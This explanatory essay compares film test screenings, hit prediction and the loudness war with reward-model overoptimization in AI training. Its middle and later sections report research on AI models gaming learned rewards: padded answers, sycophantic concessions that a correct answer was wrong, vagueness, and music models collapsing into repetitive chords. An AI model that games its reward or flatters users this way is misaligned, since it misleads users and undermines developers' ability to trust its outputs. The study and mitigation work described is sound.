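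The closest thing to a published test is *MOVIEMOD*, a forecasting system described by Eliashberg, Jonker and Sawhney (2000). In three-hour sessions, people described their filmgoing habits, saw advertising for a film, watched it and said what they would tell their friends. The system then simulated a population in which people consider or reject the film, see it, and spread good or bad word about it. Knowledge at Wharton gives the results for the two films the system was tried on. From a sample of 140 people, it forecast that *Groundhog Day* would take $69.4 million in the United States, and the film took $70.8 million. It forecast 19,352 Dutch admissions for *Shadow Conspiracy*, which had 18,612.

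Errors of 2 and 4 percent are impressive, but two films are far too few to establish accuracy. The forecasts also depended on advertising and distribution, so they don't show how much viewers' opinions of the film contributed. Eliashberg and colleagues say that their advice on advertising raised the Dutch film's revenue by almost 50 percent. That figure matches the gap between two of their own forecasts. They predicted 13,170 admissions under the distributor's original plan, which was never used, and 19,352 under the revised one. Actual admissions were 41 percent above the first forecast.

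Even with the studios' records, a fair test would be difficult, because a score influences the result it is supposed to predict. *Paranormal Activity* could sell cinema tickets only because it had tested well. If studios give high-scoring films more screens and advertising, scores will correlate with earnings even if the test audience's opinion is uninformative. A bad score can also lead a studio to promote a film more heavily. Columbia expected *Bram Stoker's Dracula* to fail after a week, so it opened the film as widely and with as much publicity as it could, and the film took over $200 million worldwide. To separate prediction from influence, a studio would have to test films and then set their release plans without looking at the scores.

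### Filmmakers' arguments

The director Ang Lee once objected to test screenings by telling Goetz that Picasso never tested his paintings. Goetz replied that a painting is one person's work and costs little, while many people make a film for an audience, and a studio may spend $150 million on it. This explains why a studio wants a say, but it doesn't answer what seems to have been Lee's point, that the version an audience prefers may not be the better film.

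In *Test screening The Movie*, the screenwriter August (2006) defends test screenings on the grounds that filmmakers can't see their own work with fresh eyes. He had just shown a film to thirty friends and colleagues. Their comments helped, but he would have preferred strangers, because his guests wanted to like the film and most of them worked in film or television. He couldn't risk inviting strangers because one might have reviewed the unfinished film online. The same fear had kept *Charlie's Angels: Full Throttle*, which he co-wrote, from being tested, and he believes that is why it was bad.

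August's view is strongest for comedy, since a joke depends on whether people laugh. Keegan says the producer Judd Apatow uses screenings to learn whether strangers find the same things funny as his writers do. A food-poisoning scene stayed in *Bridesmaids* because audiences loved it. She thinks a room of people chosen by age and address is much less useful for a deliberately uncomfortable film such as *Shame*. She judged Farrell good for the movie business and "not always perhaps good for movies". The critic Roger Ebert, whom doc.surf quotes, accepted previews as a way to learn how a rough cut plays, but objected to executives who used them as a weapon against directors and tacked on stupid happy endings.

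Ebert's distinction is about who decides how to respond to the audience. Viewers report problems but rarely write the solutions. At a preview of *Goodfellas*, people were uncomfortable during the long sequence showing Henry Hill's last day as a gangster. Martin Scorsese and his editor kept the sequence but added jump cuts, which sped it up and conveyed the effect of the drugs Hill was taking. In *The War of the Roses*, audiences disliked a scene in which a wife seems to have fed her husband his own dog. Goetz and Farrell suggested adding a shot of the dog wagging its tail, and the scores rose. From scores alone, the filmmakers would have learned only that something was wrong.

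### Training on expert edits

Ordinary preference training uses much less information than Scorsese had. The reward model is trained only on which of two answers a rater preferred, although the two may differ in length, tone, facts and structure. Nobody then decides which features of the high-scoring answers to keep.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used richer data from the same researchers' earlier work, in which trained writers edited 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction to fix faults such as clichés and needless explanation. Each paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The writers made about eight edits per paragraph, so the two versions differ only where a writer saw a problem, which helps to locate the fault, much as Stanton's roll of paper did.

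They used 1,000 of the pairs to train a small reward model to pick the edited version and to predict both quality scores. Then they tested it on 4,729 judgments of writing from five collections, along with Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, and OpenAI's o3, which received no special training for the task. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Test collection | Trained on edits | Skywork | o3 |
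|---|---|---|---|
| Human against AI writing (Synthetic Mirror) | 99.8 | 90.3 | 67.7 |
| Longer human and AI pieces (Art or Artifice) | 80.6 | 68.1 | 85.4 |
| Drafts and edits (LAMP) | 72.6 | 54.2 | 41.4 |
| Two human writers (Style Mimic) | 67.3 | 34.0 | 67.5 |
| Votes by ordinary users (LM Arena) | 51.0 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| Average of the five | 74.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 |

The first row is a weak measure of taste, because a commercial detector of AI text scored 100 on it. Without that row, the new model's lead over Skywork grows slightly, to 15 points, but its lead over o3 shrinks from 10 points to about 4. In the fifth row, which is more relevant to training on raters, the model trained on expert edits did no better than chance at predicting ordinary users' votes, and Skywork did slightly better. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that those votes are noisier than expert judgments. Experts and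 users may also want different things, in which case a developer who trains on expert edits is choosing the experts' taste over the users'.

Comparing the new model with Skywork can't show whether reasons made the difference, because the two differ in design and in all their training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained several versions of a larger model, Llama 3.1. The version that learned only from choices between paragraphs averaged 57.6 percent. Adding written explanations of the choices to its training data raised that to 70.2, even though another AI model had written them, guided by a few examples from professional writers. But the small model, trained without any explanations, did better than both, and a version of it trained only on the quality scores reached 73.4. A model can evidently learn a good deal from scores alone when a skilled reader has scored both the faulty and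 the corrected text.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the edits to train GPT-4o and Llama to find and rewrite weak phrases in new drafts. They produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, scored them with the reward model, discarded any that scored below the draft and chose the top-scoring edit from the rest. Nine professional writers, three for each draft, ranked this edit against the original and a randomly chosen edit, without being told to favour any particular quality. The top-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the original draft 2.26.

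About three quarters of the improvement over the first draft therefore came from choosing among the edits, and the rest from the editing itself. Even the random edit had passed the reward model's initial filter. The writers agreed with the model's preferences 66 percent of the time overall. They preferred the higher-scoring version only 55 percent of the time when two versions were within half a point of each other, and 80 percent of the time when they were more than three points apart.

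## What happens as optimization against a predictor gets stronger

A predictor too weak to trust on any single work can still help in choosing among many. Take a program whose scores correlate with quality at 0.35, about as well as APEX's scores tracked the streams of AI-generated songs. If scores and quality are jointly normal, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the best-scoring of n candidates beats a random one by an average of

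0.35 × m(n)

standard deviations of quality, where m(n) is the average size of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 10 draws m is 1.54, so the gain is 0.54. For 1,000 draws m is 3.24 and the gain is 1.13. The first nine extra candidates add nearly as much as the next 990.

In this case, more selection improves average quality by less and less but never lowers it. As in the earlier example of sixteen answers, the winner's score overstates its quality. With a correlation of 0.35 between score and quality, only about 12 percent of the winner's lead in score reflects higher quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that average quality always rises with the score if the predictor's errors are bell-shaped and unrelated to quality. If average quality falls, the predictor must therefore have some other flaw.

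### How selection comes to do harm

A few errors may be enormous. Suppose the same program has a fault that gives one candidate in 1,000 an absurdly high score, and that these candidates are of average quality. A pool of 10 will rarely include one, but a pool of 10,000 almost always will, and someone picking the highest score will then choose it.

| Candidates | Quality gain without the fault | Quality gain with the fault |
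|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 1.35 | 0.00 |

If the faulty candidates are also worse than average, the last figure is negative. A test set of a few hundred works would probably contain no faulty candidates, so the program's correlation with quality on that set would not reveal the problem.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that such errors can defeat the KL penalty that developers use to hold a model near its starting point. Suppose the starting model gives some nonsensical answer once in a billion tries, and the reward model scores that answer at 10,000. Training that raises its frequency to one in a thousand adds 10 to the average reward but only about 0.013 to the KL divergence. The other 999 answers in every thousand are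 no better than before. A bounded reward, or one with light-tailed errors, prevents this. According to the paper, the failure is likely under several common ways of applying the penalty, such as capping KL at a fixed value, but not inevitable, since training may raise real quality along with the reward.

Optimization can also produce works unlike any that the predictor learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on examples where the longer answer was always better. It learns to reward length, even in answers far longer than any in its training data, where extra words no longer help. The reward model makes this error every time, even without random noise, and training pushes the language model towards it.

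Reinforcement learning can move a model much further in this direction than best-of-n, which can only pick from answers the unchanged model might have written. After enough reinforcement learning, a model can routinely write answers that it would almost never have written before training.

### The early measurements

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained several models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the same reward model for all of them but varied the KL penalty to control how strongly each was optimized. Paid labellers compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labellers' approval fell well below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their predicted scores rose.

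The researchers also tested ROUGE, an older formula that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a human-written one. When they picked the best of n summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with the labellers on about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from models that had not yet had preference training, but on only about 50 percent, the level of chance, for summaries from the model trained with human feedback. A predictor's accuracy therefore depends on whose work it judges, and can disappear as that work improves.

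The collapse came in a deliberate stress test of an early reward model. Stiennon and colleagues optimized the larger of their two final models more cautiously than in that test, and it beat the human-written summaries about 65 percent of the time even after an adjustment for length.

Human judgments were too expensive for mapping the curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of the pairs to train much smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimized against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and found that two simple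 formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a reflects how fast quality rises at first, including the slowdown from the proxy's ordinary errors, and b reflects how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of candidates.

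With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the slope of the best-of-n curve, a − 2bd, is zero at d = 2, which means a KL of 4 and about 148 candidates. The gold score peaks there at 1.00 above its starting level. It is 0.83 above with only 10 candidates and 0.66 above with 60,000, so a developer who sampled 60,000 answers would end up with a worse one than a developer who sampled 10. The real experiment also went up to 60,000 candidates. Gao and colleagues had settled on the formula using at most 1,000, and it correctly predicted the rest of the curve.

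Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they could withstand more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty's only effect was to stop training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Lambert instead says that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though it may require more training steps.

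A gold model can't reveal every kind of overoptimization, because it only measures how far the proxy departs from the source of its labels. With real raters, the answers they choose can also differ from the answers that would serve them best.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Both experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, but newer work supports the general picture. Lambert calls overoptimization unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. He distinguishes it from overfitting because an overoptimized model does earn more reward, even on new prompts, but the reward was not quite the right goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that direct preference optimization has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

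The most useful revision concerns how much optimization a given predictor can support. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show how to estimate the start of the curve before optimizing anything, from a few hundred items that several people have rated. Writing K for the KL divergence, they approximate the gain in human-rated quality as

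A√K + B·K

Since d is √K, this has the same form as the 2022 formula for best-of-n, with A in place of a and B in place of −b, but here both constants follow from the ratings. If quality is measured in standard deviations, A is √2 times the correlation between the predictor's scores and the human ratings, or 0.49 for a correlation of 0.35. B depends on the items with extreme scores. When scores are spread symmetrically, B is negative if the items with very high and very low scores, taken together, are worse than average. Two predictors with the same correlation can therefore have different curves, and a developer who knows only the correlation can't tell which one will level off first.

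On summaries, translations and stories, the two-part formula predicted the gain on unseen items better than A alone did. However, the tests cover only very gentle optimization, up to a K of 0.10, while choosing the better of two answers has a K of 0.19. In a trial with actual training, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation gives for the same K.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask instead how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons. These involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. If a fraction p of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the most that any method can gain is

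σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The reasoning resembles the calculation with m(n), because the developer can do no better than the best relevant answer in the data. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise the limit. With p at 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, that limit is 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises it only to 4.7 and supports about 2.3 more units of KL, which in best-of-n means roughly ten times as many candidates.

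To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) and recorded the highest gold score each one reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M. But log M explained 99.0 percent, and it did very slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so the results support steeply diminishing returns to data more strongly than they support that exact formula. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with human preferences in place of the gold model.

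### Countermeasures

The most direct remedy is to collect new judgments as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a training run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, should add b·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. Wolf and colleagues later studied repeated rounds directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* summarises their result as showing that retraining slows overoptimization, but each round brings a smaller gain.

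Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers they disagree on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. Suppose three such models score one answer at 3.0, 0.5 and 0.4, and another at 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The first answer has the higher average, 1.3 against 1.1, but only because one model rates it so highly. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, so it picks the second answer. A milder version subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average.

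Coste and colleagues followed the 2022 design but flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, simple averaging showed overoptimization, but neither cautious method did. Reinforcement learning still needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

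These results don't contradict Lambert's view that the problem is unavoidable. An ensemble can't catch an error that all its members share. If all five models have learned from the same data that longer answers are better, even their lowest score for a padded answer will be too high. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, say in the title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

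A second reward model can also be used to detect over-optimization. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized against one model and tracked the scores from the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer produced gains on the second. The check takes little extra work, but it too misses any mistake that both halves of the data contain.

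Despite these alternatives, the KL penalty was still the most common safeguard in 2026. Lambert notes that many others have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

### Music generators trained on predicted enjoyment

A few research groups have applied preference training to music, using a hit predictor as the reward model. In *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024), a team mostly at Google DeepMind started with MusicLM, which turns a written description into a short recording. Members of the public typed in requests, heard two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to the one they preferred. The team used 300,000 of these choices to train a reward model, which picked the preferred clip 60 percent of the time.

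That is about as weak as a predictor with a correlation of 0.35. Members of the team who judged a sample of the pairs also agreed with the users only 60 percent of the time. Even so, the reward model was good enough to improve the music. Experienced listeners preferred the tuned generator to the original in 74 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. A version trained to match the request and to sound clean won 83 percent, and one trained on those two goals first and then on user preferences won 87 percent.

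The improvement depended on stopping early. The reward for user preferences began to overoptimize in under 2,000 training steps, while the other two rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimize. Cideron and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by checking the scores and listening to the music. Their results therefore show how much a weak predictor can help when people decide when to stop optimizing against it.

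Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, tuned a much smaller system that writes piano music as a list of notes. Software played the notes with a sampled piano sound, and Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, a program trained on listeners' ratings, predicted from ten seconds of audio how much people would enjoy the result. After 200 training steps and 12,800 clips, which took 50 minutes on one graphics card, the model wrote more notes, left fewer pauses and used a wider range of pitch and loudness.

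Fourteen people from a university computer science department then rated clips from before and after the tuning, without knowing which were which. The tuned model's clips scored about 1.22 points higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.002). The sample is small and unrepresentative, but the result is direct evidence that moderate optimization for predicted enjoyment can raise actual enjoyment.

The predictor's scores were a poor guide to how good the music was. Many of the tuned clips scored higher than excerpts from real performances, including a Mozart sonata at 6.95 and a piece by John Cage at 5.96. Jonason and colleagues attribute this to the predictor's limits. In a small check on ten pieces, just changing the sampled piano raised the average predicted enjoyment from 5.3 to 6.6.

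They then trained for 1,000 steps, and again for 1,000 steps without the KL penalty. Predicted enjoyment rose further, but the outputs became so alike that an average of 1,000 of them showed distinct patterns of notes. No listeners rated these versions, so the experiment shows that diversity collapsed but not whether people enjoyed individual clips less. The predictor scores each clip separately, so it doesn't penalize a clip for resembling earlier ones. People do mind repetition, which is why radio stations ask listeners about burn, meaning whether they are tired of a song.

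Musicians noticed repetitive chords in an experiment on live accompaniment. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained models to supply chords while a person plays a melody. The reward came mainly from programs that score how well chords fit a melody, not from predicted enjoyment. Models trained on this reward alone learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. Neither a KL penalty nor a rule against playing one chord more than four times in a row prevented this. One musician said of an earlier system, which the team had rebuilt for comparison, that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

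To fix this, the team added a second program, a discriminator, that learned to tell the model's chord sequences from those in real songs. The model earned extra reward for sequences the discriminator judged to be real, and monotonous ones were easy to detect. The discriminator kept learning during training, so a trick that fooled it once would not work for long. In simulations, this restored variety without losing harmony, and removing only the discriminator's reward brought the monotony back.

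Twelve experienced musicians also rated the new system higher than the rebuilt one for how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had. Those ratings can't be credited entirely to the discriminator, because the new system had learned from three collections of songs and the rebuilt one from a single collection.

### How much pressure films and models come under

A studio that tests four cuts of a film and releases the highest-scoring one is using best-of-4, which has a KL of 0.64. The illustrative curve peaks at 148 candidates, and at only four, even a crude predictor helps. Few films go through many more versions than that, because each one needs editing, perhaps reshooting, and another few hundred viewers. The tuned piano model, by contrast, went through 12,800 scored clips in less than an hour. One of the overoptimized summary models from 2020 reached a KL of about 250, and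 best-of-n would need around 10^109 candidates to match that. Gao and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in pressure, but no plausible correction would make the two similar.

The studio also shows each new cut to new viewers, who react to that version of the film, whereas a reward model usually stays fixed through thousands of updates to the language model and scores answers that its raters never saw.

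Optimization pressure on songs and programmes can still build up over many years, even if no single station or studio tests thousands of versions, because each producer starts from whatever succeeded last time. But audiences also change during those years, and producers can see when a formula stops selling, so the process gets corrections that a fixed reward model does not.

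## Loudness, length and other surface cues

Strong optimization exploits a predictor's consistent errors, many of which come from surface cues. A callout survey plays listeners only the hook of each song. The people whose choices trained MusicRL compared pairs of 20-second clips, and a rater who compares chatbot answers usually has many other pairs to judge. In tests this short, the candidates are often similar in the qualities that matter most, so people tend to choose based on the first difference they notice. The drawbacks of loudness or length may appear only later, when an hour of loud music becomes tiring or a reader has to search five paragraphs for one fact.

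In side-by-side tests, a cue also helps only if one option has more of it than the other. A recording benefits from being 3 decibels louder than its rival. If the rival's producer adds the same 3 decibels, neither recording has an advantage, and both keep any damage to the sound. Record companies competed this way for decades in what the industry calls the loudness war.

### How recordings became louder

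Engineers measure the loudness of a whole recording in LUFS, a scale on which one unit equals one decibel and values closer to zero are louder. A song at −8 LUFS is 6 decibels louder than one at −14. The measurement follows an international standard and leaves out very quiet passages, as *Speech Loudness in Broadcasting and Streaming* (2024) explains, so that long pauses don't lower a programme's measured loudness.

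When two clips differ only in volume, people often think the louder one sounds better. The ear is less sensitive to deep bass and high treble at low volumes, so turning up a recording makes it sound fuller. However, Wendl and Lee found that ratings of loudness and quality rose together for rock and jazz but not for electronic music, as Campbell, Paterson and van der Linde (2017) report in *Listener preferences for alternative dynamic-range-compressed audio configurations*.

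A digital recording has a fixed maximum level, and once its peaks reach that ceiling an engineer can't just turn it up. Dynamic range compression makes the recording louder by turning down the loudest moments and then raising everything. Suppose a song's drum hits reach the ceiling and its average level is 18 decibels below. A limiter, which is a severe kind of compressor, can hold every peak to 8 decibels below the ceiling. Turning the whole song up by 8 decibels then brings the peaks back to the ceiling and the average to about 10 decibels below it, so the drum hits stand out 8 decibels less. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* (2026) compares three releases of Nirvana's "Something in the Way". In the choruses of the 2021 remaster, the peaks run along a flat limit just under the ceiling, while a release on the audiophile label MFSL leaves them room.

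*From Data to Hits* (Țînț and Drăgulin, 2025) measured the top 30 songs on Billboard's year-end singles chart for each of four years. The peak-to-loudness ratio in the last column is the gap between a song's highest peak and its overall loudness, and a smaller gap usually means more compression.

| Year | Average loudness (LUFS) | Peak-to-loudness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −12.5 | 12.6 |
| 2000 | about −9.5 | 10.6 |
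| 2010 | −8.0 | 9.3 |
| 2020 | −8.8 | 9.3 |

(The loudness for 2000 follows from the average of −9.7 for all 120 songs.) Țînț and Drăgulin bought every song from Apple Music, so some of the older ones may be later, louder remasters. The loudest song, at −4.2 LUFS, was a hit from 1990. If remasters are common in the sample, the real rise was larger than the table shows. Over a longer period the rise was slower, about one decibel every eight years according to Scientific American's *Is Pop Music Evolving, or Is It Just Getting Louder?*. The collection behind that estimate has a similar weakness, because it includes only old songs that were still popular enough for someone to digitize.

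Deruty, in *'Dynamic Range' and the Loudness War*, agrees that recordings got louder but argues that they did not become less dynamic. The answer depends largely on how dynamics are defined. The peak-to-loudness ratio mostly reflects brief events such as drum hits, while loudness range compares a song's quieter passages with its louder ones. In *Mastering trends in 2024*, the mastering engineer Ian Stewart (2024) found no meaningful relationship between loudness and loudness range in 54 songs that reached Billboard's global top ten in early 2024. The third-loudest song had the third-largest range. A producer can evidently flatten the drum hits and still keep a quiet verse before a loud chorus.

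### Listening tests at equal loudness

To learn whether listeners like compression itself or only the loudness it adds, an experimenter has to play the same music with and without the added loudness. Croghan (2013), in *Perceived Quality of Recorded Music Processed through Compression Hearing Aids*, asked 24 people with normal hearing to compare six versions of a rock excerpt and six of a classical one, ranging from no compression to very heavy compression. Each excerpt was about 13 seconds long. In one set, the more compressed versions were also louder, as they would be on a CD. In the other, Croghan matched the loudness of the versions.

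When loudness varied, listeners on average preferred mild compression. When loudness was matched, mild compression made no difference and listeners liked heavier compression less. Campbell and colleagues, describing the journal version of the experiment, add that heavy compression made listeners less likely to prefer a clip even when it was also louder. Approval therefore rose over the first few decibels and later fell, much like the overoptimization curves for reward models. For comparison, Croghan measured commercial rock and pop recordings from 2006 to 2011, which were near the loud end of the experiment's range.

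Campbell and colleagues tested which kind of compression people dislike. They took ten seconds of a pop band that none of their 130 listeners would have known and made 13 versions at the same average level. Some versions used a gentler kind of compression, which reduces a sound 9 decibels above the threshold to 5 decibels above it. Others used limiting, which reduces the same sound to less than 1 decibel above the threshold. The researchers applied each kind to the separate instruments and voices, to groups of them, or to the finished mix. Listeners chose the version with heavy limiting of the finished mix less often than chance would predict, and they chose the version with heavy use of the gentler kind on the separate tracks more often. Engineers commonly limit the finished mix to make a record louder. However, the experiment used only one piece of music, and the uncompressed version did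 no better than chance.

Real remasters produced a weaker result. In *Perceptual effects of dynamic range compression in popular music*, Hjortkjær and Walther-Hansen played music students original recordings and more compressed remasters at matched loudness. According to Campbell and colleagues, the 22 students chose the originals 54.4 percent of the time, which is within the range of chance. When they heard the same pair again, they changed their minds on 46 percent of trials. Remasters also differ from originals in other ways, such as the balance of bass and treble, but the students can't have found the difference very striking if they reversed nearly half their choices. Heavy compression seems to do real but modest harm, less than many critics of the loudness war have claimed.

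Habit may also affect what listeners prefer. In the 1950s, Kirk found that 210 students liked full-range recordings least and preferred ones with the deepest and highest sounds cut off, which was how AM radio sounded. Some of them then attended thirteen 40-minute sessions of full-range recordings and began to choose those more often. Another group listened to narrow-range recordings and came to prefer those. A listening test therefore partly measures what people are used to hearing, and after twenty years of loud records, listeners may prefer them.

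There is little evidence on whether loudness affects sales. Croghan wrote in 2013 that there was little to support the industry's belief that more compressed music sells better. The mastering engineer Ian Shepherd goes further in *Why the Loudness War Still Isn't Over*, saying that research has failed to find any connection between loudness and commercial success, but he names no study. The top-ten songs on Stewart's list ranged from −11.1 LUFS, for a Taylor Swift song, to −6 LUFS, so a song doesn't need to be extremely loud to succeed. The list can't show whether loudness helped, because it doesn't include measurements of similar songs that failed.

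### What happened after normalization

Loudness normalization removes a louder song's advantage at playback. The Audio Engineering Society's guide *Loudness Normalization* describes the basic procedure, in which software measures the loudness of a whole file and then turns it up or down to match a target. Spotify recommends −14 LUFS. At that target, the software turns a song at −8 down by 6 decibels and leaves a song at −14 alone. If both songs originally peaked at the maximum level, only the second still does, and the first now peaks 6 decibels lower. The two songs have the same average loudness, but the drums hit harder in the less compressed one, so the extra compression weakened the other song's drums without making it louder at playback.

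Matching the loudness of each track separately would make a quiet ballad as loud as the rock song before it on the album. Grimm, a researcher in Utrecht, worked with the streaming service Tidal to analyse 4.2 million albums. Grimm recommended adjusting the volume of each album as a whole, which keeps the differences in loudness between its tracks, and Tidal adopted the method.

Loudness normalization seems to have worked in broadcasting. The European Broadcasting Union first issued its loudness recommendation in 2010, and *Speech Loudness in Broadcasting and Streaming* credits such regional rules with ending broadcasting's loudness war and audiences' constant need to adjust the volume.

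Recorded music changed much less. Shepherd predicted in 2009 that Spotify would end the loudness war, and said in 2015 that YouTube had ended it. He now calls both claims over-optimistic. The hits of 2020 were 0.8 decibels quieter than those of 2010, but their peak-to-loudness ratio was the same, so engineers had turned the songs down slightly without making them more dynamic. Stewart's songs from 2024 averaged −8.3 LUFS, between the 2010 and 2020 averages, although they come from a different chart. *Exploring trends in audio mixes and masters* (2024) found that about 79 percent of the mastered tracks it analysed were louder than Spotify's recommended level.

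Part of the explanation is that normalization does not reach everyone. *8 Bits to End the Loudness War* notes that listeners and devices often bypass it, disable it or apply it inconsistently. Shepherd says that SoundCloud, Bandcamp and most browser players did not use it when he wrote, and he estimates that about one listener in five still heard music at its original level. A louder master remains a sensible choice if it does no harm with the other four. When he surveyed members of an online audio group, more than three quarters of the artists, engineers and producers turned normalization off, compared with 17 percent of ordinary users. The people who decide how loud a record will be are therefore still comparing it with others without normalization. Shepherd adds that labels and artists continue to press for loud masters because they believe loudness is part of a genre's sound.

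### Shorter introductions

Songs also compete for attention in their first few seconds, because a listener can skip to another one. Léveillé Gauvin (2018), in *Drawing listener attention in popular music*, analysed 303 American top-ten singles from 1986 to 2015 and found changes consistent with this competition. The voice came in after about 23 seconds on average in 1986 and after about five by 2015, according to a news agency report in the South China Morning Post. Tempo also increased, though less sharply.

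Streaming services have given producers a financial reason to keep listeners through a song's opening. A bachelor's thesis from Hamburg, *Auswirkung von Streamingdiensten auf Musikproduktionen am Beispiel von Max Martin*, reports that a play counts only after 30 seconds and then earns between 0.2 and 0.9 cents. But this rule can't have caused most of the shortening of introductions, which began long before streaming became the main way to hear music. Even in 1986, the average song reached its first vocal within 30 seconds.

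If streaming had sped up the process, the trend should have steepened in the 2010s. *Catering to the impatient digital listener* (2024) extended the analysis to 2020 and added the top ten songs on Spotify from 2016 onward. Most of the long-term trends continued, but there was only weak evidence that Spotify had an additional effect. There is also little sign that an early vocal makes a song more popular. Léveillé Gauvin compared 60 popular songs from 2015 with 60 less popular ones by the same artists and found none of the expected differences. An artist's songs may be too similar for such a test to detect a small effect. A shift in fashion towards genres whose songs begin with vocals would produce the same long-term trend without any competition for attention.

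### Length, format and flattery in chatbot answers

A rater can see which of two answers is longer, and which has headings, lists and bold type, before reading either. Unlike loudness, these features can make an answer better. A longer answer may include a necessary warning, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. Length becomes a surface cue when the extra words add nothing useful, and a reward model can't easily distinguish padding from useful detail.

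In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models on open datasets with a reward that depended only on the length of the answer. This reproduced most of the improvement they got from ordinary reward models. The models were small by today's standards, and the result is better evidence about the weakness of that period's data and tests than about current chatbots.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looked for other cues inside a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a program that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to something recognisable, such as an expression of thanks. Removing a feature and scoring the answer again shows how much it contributed to the reward. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised the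 reward. The reward also rose when the chatbot said that it was wrong and the user was right, even though its original answer had been correct. The phrase "I don't know" lowered the reward, even for an answer the human rater had preferred.

This reward model also penalised web addresses. A reader of the post searched the training data and found 1,139 pairs in which only one answer contained a secure web address. Raters had rejected that answer in 940 of them, or 83 percent. They probably had other reasons, such as invented links, but the reward model learned to penalise the address itself. The model was old, small and not very accurate, so newer ones may not have the same quirks, but it shows how a pattern in raters' choices can become a rule that none of them intended.

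Comparing a reward model's preferences with people's can separate what raters like from what the model has exaggerated. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature changed at a time: length, structure such as lists, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. It compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered version. The paper's measure of disagreement exceeded 50 percent for vagueness and jargon, was substantial for length and sycophancy, and was only about 15 percent for structure. General-purpose language models acting as judges also disagreed with people, most of all on length and vagueness.

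People evidently like structured answers about as much as reward models do, so a chatbot that uses many lists may be giving its raters what they want. No comparison with raters' choices can show whether those lists help readers. The reward models did, however, misjudge how raters feel about vagueness and jargon, and better data could correct that mistake even if raters' taste stayed the same. The loudness war was mostly a problem with people's taste rather than with predicting it, because real listeners preferred the louder clip. Preference training can have both problems at once.

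### Scoring answers as if they were equally long

Developers can't turn a long answer down as a streaming service turns down a loud song. They can estimate how much its length influenced the vote and subtract that amount from the score. The usual method adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB + c·d)))

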